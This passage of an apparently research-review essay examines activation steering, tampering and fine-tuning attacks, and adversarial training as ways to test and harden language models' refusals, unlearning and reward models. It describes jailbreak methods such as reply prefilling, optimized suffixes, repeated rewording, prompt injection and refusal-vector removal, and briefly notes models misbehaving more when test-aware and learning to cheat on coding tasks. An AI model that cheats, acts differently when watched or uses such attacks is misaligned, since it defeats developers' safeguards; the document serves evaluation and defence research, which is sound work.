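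The same summary reports that, across six steering conditions, the model misbehaved more where it showed more awareness of being tested. The trend was the opposite in Claude Sonnet 4.5's audits. Six conditions are too few to support a firm conclusion, but if removing suspicion caused the misbehaviour, one would expect less misbehaviour where awareness was higher.

### Misalignment from a steering vector

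The same question arises for a study of emergent misalignment. This happens when training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether steering can cause emergent misalignment without changing the model's weights. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran it and the original on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. They then added three times this average to the original model's activations while it read a prompt and wrote the first three tokens of its answer.

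The table gives the percentage of 313 harmful requests that received a harmful and coherent answer, as judged by other language models.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
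| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

(For Qwen3.5-27B, the paper also gives a rate of 33.6% under what appear to be the same settings, so small differences between columns mean little.)

Requiring answers to be coherent rules out the crudest kind of damage. When steering was applied at an earlier group of layers, the rate of coherent, harmful answers in Qwen3.5-27B was 0.3% at strength 1, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. The zero does not mean the model had become safe, since only 4 of its 313 answers at strength 5 were coherent. At strength 3, 40 of the 63 coherent answers were harmful.

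Cao and colleagues also made a vector from a model fine-tuned on secure code. Steering with it produced 313 answers, all coherent and none harmful. This shows that the direction matters, provided the two vectors were about equally long. Cao and colleagues multiplied both by three without first scaling them to the same length, so if fine-tuning on secure code changed the activations less, steering with its vector would have been weaker. A random vector of matched length would be a better control, and one is needed because, as Cao and colleagues note, Korznikov and colleagues found in 2025 that even random vectors can weaken refusals.

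The steered models also don't reliably reproduce the models that supplied the vectors, so they are a poor guide to what fine-tuning did, even when both misbehave. Fine-tuned Llama hardly ever answered harmful requests, yet steering with its vector raised the rate to 20.5%. The model fine-tuned on secure code gave harmful answers to 9.9% of requests, but steering with its vector produced none. In Qwen3.5-27B, steering did almost nothing at strength 1, which is the average size of the change that fine-tuning made.

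The benchmark is also limited to openly harmful requests, so it tests whether a model refuses. Cao and colleagues themselves distinguish emergent misalignment from a failure to refuse, because a misaligned model may turn down direct requests and still give sinister answers to open-ended questions. Their results are good evidence that these vectors disable refusal while leaving the text readable, but much weaker evidence that they cause broad misalignment.

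### Is steering a kind of prompting?

If steering and prompting changed a model in the same way, a steered test would say more about what users could bring about with text. Bigelow and colleagues argue that both change how strongly the model believes that some concept applies, such as a narcissistic persona. In their account, examples in the prompt act as evidence, and steering changes the prior belief that the model starts from. The log-odds of behaving according to the concept are

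am + b + γN^(1 − α)

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the starting belief. The constants a and γ set how much steering and examples count, and α makes each additional example count for less than the one before.

Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds reach zero when √N = 4, so the persona takes over after 16 examples. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the persona takes over when √N = 2, after 4 examples. Steering can therefore make it much easier for a prompt to bring out the persona, and the change can be abrupt.

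They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes-or-no questions, using up to 128 examples for each of five personas. The formula, fitted to some steering strengths, predicted the model's average behaviour at others with a correlation of 0.98. It predicted how many examples it would take to switch the model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.97.

Mishra and colleagues call this a useful abstraction but see a "fundamental disconnect at the level of internal behavior". Under their theorem, a prompt that reproduces a given steered state may not exist. In their experiment with demonstrations, examples of compliance moved activations away from the steered ones. They conclude that steering gives stronger control because it reaches states that prompts can't.

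Both groups can be right because they compare different things. Bigelow and colleagues predict one number, the log-odds of a behaviour, while Mishra and colleagues compare whole activations, each made up of thousands of numbers. Two activations can be far apart and still give the same log-odds, as in the harmless cases of divergence that Grant and colleagues describe, but the two may affect other behaviours differently.

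The high correlations don't show that the model literally holds beliefs that steering updates. An S-shaped curve with four adjustable constants would fit many processes that rise smoothly from never to always, and behaviour is easier to predict at steering strengths that lie between those used for fitting. The formula also fails when steering is strong. For some personas it held only up to a strength of 1.5 in either direction, and Bigelow and colleagues attribute the failure to activations leaving the region where the belief is defined. For a safety test, this suggests using the weakest steering that has an effect and checking whether a prompt can produce the same behaviour.

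### Training with the vector switched on

Steering can also be useful when the steered state doesn't need to be natural. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, then added them to models during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach those traits. Afterwards, they removed the vectors and tested the models on ordinary questions.

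Simple arithmetic explains why steering a model towards evil during fine-tuning can keep it from becoming evil. Suppose the training examples show a trait at level 1 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the missing 1. If a steering vector already supplies it, training doesn't push the weights in that direction, and removing the vector returns the model to 0. If the vector supplies 0.6, the weights learn to add the remaining 0.4. If it supplies 1.5, they learn to subtract 0.5, so the finished model would have less of the trait than it started with.

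The arithmetic holds only if the effects of the vector and the weights add up, which they might not if steering puts the model in a very unusual state. In practice, the models that Chen, Arditi and colleagues trained with steering and tested without it acquired much less of the trait than normally fine-tuned models. They also kept more of their general knowledge than models that were fine-tuned normally and then steered away from the trait. When the data was designed to teach the trait, steering at a single layer did not always prevent it, and steering at several layers worked better.

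Later work has reproduced parts of this. Luo and colleagues confirmed that the vectors bring out the three traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they didn't repeat the training experiment. In 2025, Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues each reported a similar training effect using ordinary text, a method they call inoculation prompting. The developer prompts the model for the bad behaviour during training and leaves the prompt out afterwards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes using prompts that present cheating on coding tasks as acceptable, so that a model that learns to cheat in training is less likely to generalize to worse behaviour. Anthropic had used such prompts in many of its coding environments since training Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. If text has the same effect as a vector, the benefit doesn't depend on the activations being artificial.

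### Steering in a released product

A developer can also leave steering on after release. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the system card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, listed steering vectors among the hidden safeguards meant to make the model less useful for developing frontier AI. After strong objections, Anthropic changed this within 48 hours, and it now visibly sends requests related to frontier AI development to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

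People whose requests triggered those safeguards would have received the steered model's output during normal use, so it matters little to them whether a prompt could produce the same activations. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend that safety evaluations cover the steering a developer deploys as well as the model's weights.

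## Whether artificial attacks predict robustness to text

People who can only type to a chatbot can't attack its embeddings, activations or weights, but researchers use such attacks to test and train chatbots, partly because they take little compute. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) needed 600 forward and 600 backward passes to optimize a disturbance to a model's embeddings or activations. One common search for adversarial text took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes.

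The savings are useful only if results from artificial attacks transfer to text attacks. A model might resist text attacks despite failing under artificial ones, or still fail under text attacks after being trained to resist artificial ones.

### What an artificial attack covers

Every prompt of n tokens is also a sequence of n input vectors, so an attacker who can choose any n vectors can do everything that an attacker limited to n tokens can do. If the best possible vector attack fails, no text of that length can succeed. But if an attack succeeds with vectors that match no tokens, there may be no text that has the same effect.

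This argument holds only if the optimizer is perfect, and real optimizers miss some attacks that would work. In one earlier experiment, optimized vectors could not make a model produce a harmful response, even though the model readily copied the same response from a text prompt.

Most embedding attacks also keep each vector within a distance ε of the original token's embedding. In the three-token language, A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1) are 1.41 apart. If ε is 0.5, no allowed change to A reaches B, so the attack doesn't cover even that one-token substitution. Steering is restricted differently, because it adds the same vector at every position. A model could withstand either attack and still fail on ordinary text.

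### Tampering with unlearned models

Che and colleagues measured how well the success of artificial attacks predicts the success of text attacks. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These methods try to remove particular knowledge from a model, in this case biology knowledge that people could misuse. The researchers measured this knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. They used eight versions from each training run and one public model, for a total of 65 models.

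Each model faced eleven attacks. Five changed only the text. The other six, called tampering, changed the model's internal state or its weights. One disturbed the embeddings, one disturbed the activations, one deleted unimportant weights, and three fine-tuned the model briefly, in one case on unrelated Wikipedia text. Each attack had to work across many questions, so it couldn't succeed by forcing one particular answer.

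The table gives test scores in percent for some of the methods, using the version of each that best balances forgetting and general ability.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
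| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

(TAR's resistance is less impressive than it looks, because the model could barely write fluent text.)

The models must still have had most of the biology knowledge in their weights before fine-tuning, rather than learning it again. Some of the fine-tuning used only non-hazardous biology papers, and a single update on such text raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

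Across the 65 models, the success of four tampering attacks correlated with the success of the text attacks. The four attacks were disturbing embeddings, disturbing activations, deleting weights, and fine-tuning on unrelated text. Text attacks predicted one another better, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97. Che and colleagues also used four other measurements to predict each model's worst result under text attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four measurements included tampering. Tampering therefore added some information, but text attacks already provided most of it.

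Part of the correlation may arise because Che and colleagues measured an attack's success by how much it raised the test score. A model that has forgotten almost nothing scores close to 70% before any attack, so no attack can raise its score much, while a model that has fallen to 26% has far more room to rise. Comparing lightly and heavily unlearned models could therefore produce a correlation even if the attacks had little else in common. Che and colleagues gave less weight to models with poor unlearning, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also acknowledge that the 65 models come from only a few training runs, so they are not 65 independent observations.

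### Which way the fine-tuning estimate errs

Che and colleagues also propose using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what text attacks could do. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of 65 models. It did so on 60 of the 65 in a further test with attacks from the UK AI Security Institute that the defences' developers had not seen.

The results contradict the paper's statement that fine-tuning can "conservatively over-estimate a model's robustness". Fine-tuning usually recovers more knowledge than text attacks do, so it underestimates robustness, which is a safer error for a developer than overestimating it.

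The estimate is also very loose. On the seven selected models other than TAR, the best text attacks scored 27 to 39% and the best tampering attacks scored 57 to 71%. The correlation between the two scores across these models is almost exactly zero, going by the paper's rounded figures. Fine-tuning therefore sets a rough ceiling on what text might recover, but it doesn't show which unlearning method is most vulnerable to text.

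A low score after fine-tuning would be more informative, because if even brief retraining couldn't restore the knowledge, a prompt probably couldn't either. None of the unlearned models that remained fluent scored low after fine-tuning.

The evidence is weaker for refusals. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine existing models, eight of them trained by their developers to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to be more effective than text attacks, but the success of tampering attacks showed no clear correlation with the success of the five text attacks. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. The success of tampering did correlate well with that of a separate text attack carried out over several turns.

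### Counting the vectors in a soft prompt

Che and colleagues ask whether an attack succeeds. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* instead asks how much input a behaviour needs. It defines the conditional distance to a behaviour as

C = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T

where L(n) is the loss on the target behaviour after optimizing a soft prompt of n vectors, and T is a loss that counts as success. Unlike fine-tuning, a soft prompt can only bring out what the model can already do.

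The table shows the loss when small Pythia models had to repeat a string of five tokens indefinitely.

| Vectors in the soft prompt | 70 million parameters | 160 million | 410 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 5.22 | 3.39 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.579 | 1.40 |
| 64 | 0.32 | 0.0087 | 0.0236 |

If T is 1, the 160-million-parameter model needs between 5 and 16 vectors. Repeating a single token needs only one, with a loss of 0.177, so the measure ranks the two tasks sensibly.

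It works less well for comparing models. With 16 vectors, the largest model did worse than both smaller ones. This is more likely because the optimizer got stuck than because the largest model is the furthest from a very simple behaviour at T = 1. The paper notes that the result can depend on the optimizer's settings and the path training takes.

The number of vectors is also a poor guide to the length of an equivalent text prompt. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys about 16 bits. An input vector in the 160-million-parameter model has 768 numbers of 16 bits each, or 12,288 bits in total, as many as nearly 800 tokens. The model can't use all of those bits, but one vector could still have the same effect as a long prompt, or an effect that no text prompt could produce.

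The number of soft-prompt vectors needed to produce a behaviour sets a lower limit on the number of text tokens needed, because any text prompt is also a soft prompt. A behaviour that truly needs 64 vectors therefore needs at least 64 tokens. In practice, the optimizer may miss a shorter soft prompt that works, so a safety evaluation would have to repeat the search with different starting points and settings before treating a large count as reassuring.

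### Text and steering on the same models

Mishra and colleagues compared a text attack with a steering attack on 572 harmful requests. The text attack is simple and needs no optimization, but the attacker must control how the model's reply begins, which some programming interfaces allow but ordinary chat windows usually don't. The table gives the percentage of replies without a stock refusal phrase.

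| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 55.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 49.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.7 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to refuse while an optimizer disturbs its activations. In Llama-3-8B, it stopped the text attack completely but hardly affected steering, so the steering result was a very poor predictor of the model's resistance to this text attack.

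The 0% means only that the model resists this attack, not that it is safe from text. *MIXAT* (Dékány and colleagues, 2025) tested a publicly released Llama-3-8B trained with latent adversarial training, which may or may not be the same version. At least one of several text attacks succeeded on 16 of 40 harmful requests (40%). The 91% is also uncertain, because a reply without a refusal phrase can still be useless or garbled.

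*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) offers a possible reason why training against disturbed activations gives so little protection from steering. In Llama-2-7B-chat, this training concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in fewer directions, with two capturing about 75% of the variation. The model resisted refusal vectors taken from other models better than before. But its own refusal vector became more precise, and removing it did more damage than the same attack did to models trained in two other ways. If Llama-3-8B changed similarly, the training would have made refusal more reliable on text inputs but also easier to find and remove. This is a guess, because the paper tested only one model.

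### How a correlation can hide the gap

The text and steering columns in the table above have a correlation of 0.94, so the results from Mishra and colleagues do not contradict the correlations that Che and colleagues found.

A correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, however much each one changes. The model with latent adversarial training fits the pattern well because it has the lowest rate in both columns. Its steering rate is 8 points below the original Llama's and its text rate is 93 points below. These count as matching changes in the correlation because the steering rates vary so little overall.

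The correlation of 0.94 also depends entirely on that one model. Among the other six, the correlation is −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. A developer therefore couldn't use the 0.94 to estimate a new model's text rate from its steering rate.

Correlations can also stop holding when developers train against one of the attacks. If models differ mainly in how thoroughly they have unlearned something, that difference affects every attack. But a defence designed for one kind of attack can change that attack's success rate without changing the others. The correlation that a developer measured before adding the defence would then no longer apply.

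### Training against the worst disturbance

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training loop. Its usual objective, as Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, define it, is

minimize over θ: the average over prompts x of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ; θ) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is a disturbance to the prompt's embeddings, Δ is the set of allowed disturbances and L is the loss. For each prompt, the inner step searches for the disturbance that makes the model behave worst. The outer step then changes the weights to improve the model's behaviour under that disturbance, and the two steps repeat with the updated model.

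For harmful requests, a common loss is

L = log p(harmful answer) − log p(refusal)

Suppose on the plain request the model gives a particular harmful answer a probability of 1% and a particular refusal 90%. The loss is then log 0.01 − log 0.9, or about −4.5. If the worst disturbance changes the probabilities to 40% and 20%, the loss rises to 0.69, and the model is trained to reduce it. A further term keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to its original ones, since otherwise it could learn to refuse everything.

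The inner search takes a lot of compute when it runs over text. An early method that trained on optimized text needed over 100 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters, which *MIXAT* estimates would cost about $192. In 2024, Xhonneux et al. introduced continuous adversarial training, which moves the search to the token embeddings, where gradients make it much faster. The same year, Casper et al. and Sheshadri et al. moved it to the activations of later layers, a method called latent adversarial training.

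*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tries to explain why disturbing embeddings in training should help against text attacks. It analyses a simplified transformer and proves an upper limit on the model's error under such attacks. The limit falls as the disturbances allowed in training get larger. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related result by Fu and colleagues, in which training against adversarial suffixes of one length protects against much longer ones, up to a length that grows as the square of the training length. These results make some transfer plausible, but neither covers an attacker who rephrases the request.

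### Disturbing altered prompts

Dékány and colleagues designed MixAT to cover rephrasing as well. It first rewrites a harmful request in one of 40 persuasive styles, then searches for the worst disturbance around the rewritten version. If R(x) is the set of rewritten versions of x, the search covers

x′ + δ, with x′ in R(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

By default, half the training batches use rewritten requests and half use the originals, with disturbances added to both.

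The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The first three columns give the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which text attacks succeeded. The last gives the percentage of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. These harmless requests come from a set designed to identify models that refuse too much.

| Training | Optimized suffix | Repeated rewording | Any text attack tested | Harmless requests answered |
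|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.5 | 67.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Disturbed embeddings only | 7.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Disturbed activations (released model) | 0.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 63.6 |
| Disturbed activations (retrained) | 17.5 | 37.5 | 67.5 | 84.4 |
| Rewritten text only | 52.5 | 22.5 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| Embeddings and rewritten text separately | 20.0 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 32.8 |
| MixAT | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |

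Training on perturbed embeddings cut the success rate of optimized suffixes from 47.5% to 7.5%, although no suffixes appeared in the training. It did nothing against an attacker that keeps rewording the request. Training on rewritten text made rewording less successful but didn't help against suffixes. Robustness to one text attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another.

MixAT did better than using the two kinds of training separately, so centring the disturbances on rewritten text seems to help. But the test had only 40 requests, so the difference between 25.0% and 37.5% is five requests. Results also vary from run to run. Dékány and colleagues attacked one model three times, and at least one attack succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of requests in the three runs.

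The abstract gives MixAT's overall failure rate as below 20%. Three of the four models in the main comparison had rates of 7.5 to 15.0%, but Llama-3-8B's was not below 20%. Adding some optimized suffixes to the training lowered Llama's rate to 15.0% but took nearly eight times as much compute on the same hardware.

The training made Llama much less useful. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 60.8% to 59.1%, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from almost all to 40%, and its conversation score fell from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100. Any model looks more robust when it refuses more often, so some of the gain may reflect general caution rather than a better ability to recognize harmful requests. The released model trained on disturbed activations answered more of the harmless requests but failed on more of the harmful ones, so neither model does better on both.

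MixAT cost an estimated $21.90 for Llama-3-8B, compared with $32.30 for training on perturbed embeddings alone. Each MixAT step took about 70% longer, but training ran for 300 steps instead of 760. Generating the attacks in advance on the original model, instead of during training, raised Llama's overall failure rate from 25.0% to 52.5%. A developer therefore can't save money by reusing attacks prepared in advance without losing robustness.

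### Covering more of the text people write

Hu and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of prompts makes the model safe only on prompts close to those. This would explain why adversarially trained models can refuse an optimized string but comply with a translation or a simple rewording.

Their method starts from harmful answers and uses a diffusion language model to write many different prompts that could lead to them, then applies the usual disturbances to the embeddings of those prompts. They report considerably better robustness to text attacks than earlier methods. Their version limits the number of search steps but not the size of a disturbance, so the search could in principle turn one prompt into any other of the same length. They still needed the extra prompts, which suggests that the inputs an optimizer finds in practice matter more than the range it is allowed to search.

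They also prove that the risk on the generated prompts differs from the risk on real ones by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε now measures how much the two distributions of prompts differ, from 0 to 1. For whole prompts, ε is probably close to 1, because two sources of text rarely give similar probabilities to the same long passage. That would make the bound too loose to be useful, so the case for the method depends on its measured results.

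Training on text attacks has also become more practical. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains models to resist prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or website that an AI agent reads. It uses another language model to find strong text attacks during training and also changes the loss. With up to 800 attempts per task, the strongest attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against SecPO, compared with 78.8% against the previous best defence. Across three strong attacks, training on the text attacks cut success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 relative to that defence, and the new loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

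### Reward models

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber and colleagues) tests the same kind of transfer in reward models, where success is easier to define than for a chatbot. An attacker succeeds by editing a response that people rejected until it scores higher than the one they preferred, or by raising a good response's score with an irrelevant sentence.

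The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model in several ways. One method disturbed every token's embedding in the direction that most increased the loss. The table gives the success rate of each attack, with the average number of edits in parentheses. The search stopped after 512 edits if it had not succeeded.

| Training | Token swaps guided by gradients | Natural-looking word swaps | Inserted sentence |
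|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Disturbed embeddings | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Combined | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training with disturbed embeddings made attacks take somewhat more effort but prevented few from succeeding. Training on inserted sentences, which are ordinary text, protected slightly better even against token swaps. Disturbing embeddings also slightly improved robustness to inserted sentences, but this gain isn't reliable, since stronger disturbances didn't increase it.

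The combined method trains reward models on disturbed embeddings, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and simple edits such as typing errors. Tamber and colleagues used these reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. Another language model, acting as judge, then compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained using an ordinary reward model. With the stronger version of the combined method, the judge preferred the new model's answers 46.5% of the time and the other model's 42.5%, and the rest were ties. With a larger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%.

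The new models also drifted less during training, which is consistent with their reward models being harder to exploit. But Tamber and colleagues didn't run this test with disturbed embeddings alone, so the result doesn't show that the artificial inputs contributed to the gain. Their attacks also started from real responses, whereas the learned nonsense that beat GPT-5's answers came from a search that didn't have to start from sensible text.

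### Matching the test to the attacker

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can steer the model themselves, so a successful steering test directly measures the danger they pose. The Llama model tested by Mishra and colleagues resisted every text attempt, but that resistance would give its developer little protection after an open release. The same applies to a hosted model if its weights might leak.

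If a customer can fine-tune a hosted model but can't access its activations, fine-tuning tests apply directly to that customer and steering tests don't.

Text attacks directly test robustness against people who can only type. Their results give a lower limit on what such people could achieve, because a better attack might exist. Fine-tuning can give a rough upper estimate. For representation rerouting, the resulting range was 28 to 66% on the biology test. A developer can narrow that range by raising the lower limit with stronger and more varied text attacks, or by reducing the upper estimate with a defence that withstands fine-tuning. Steering and embedding attacks are useful for finding weaknesses that deserve a text search, but their success rates can't replace the results of that search.

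The possible attacks also depend on what kind of text access a service gives. A service that accepts token IDs allows attacks that fail the round-trip check, and one that lets users begin the model's reply allows the text attack used by Mishra and colleagues. For a reward model, the attacker is the language model in training, which can write only tokens, so tests on edited and generated responses match that threat better than tests on disturbed embeddings.
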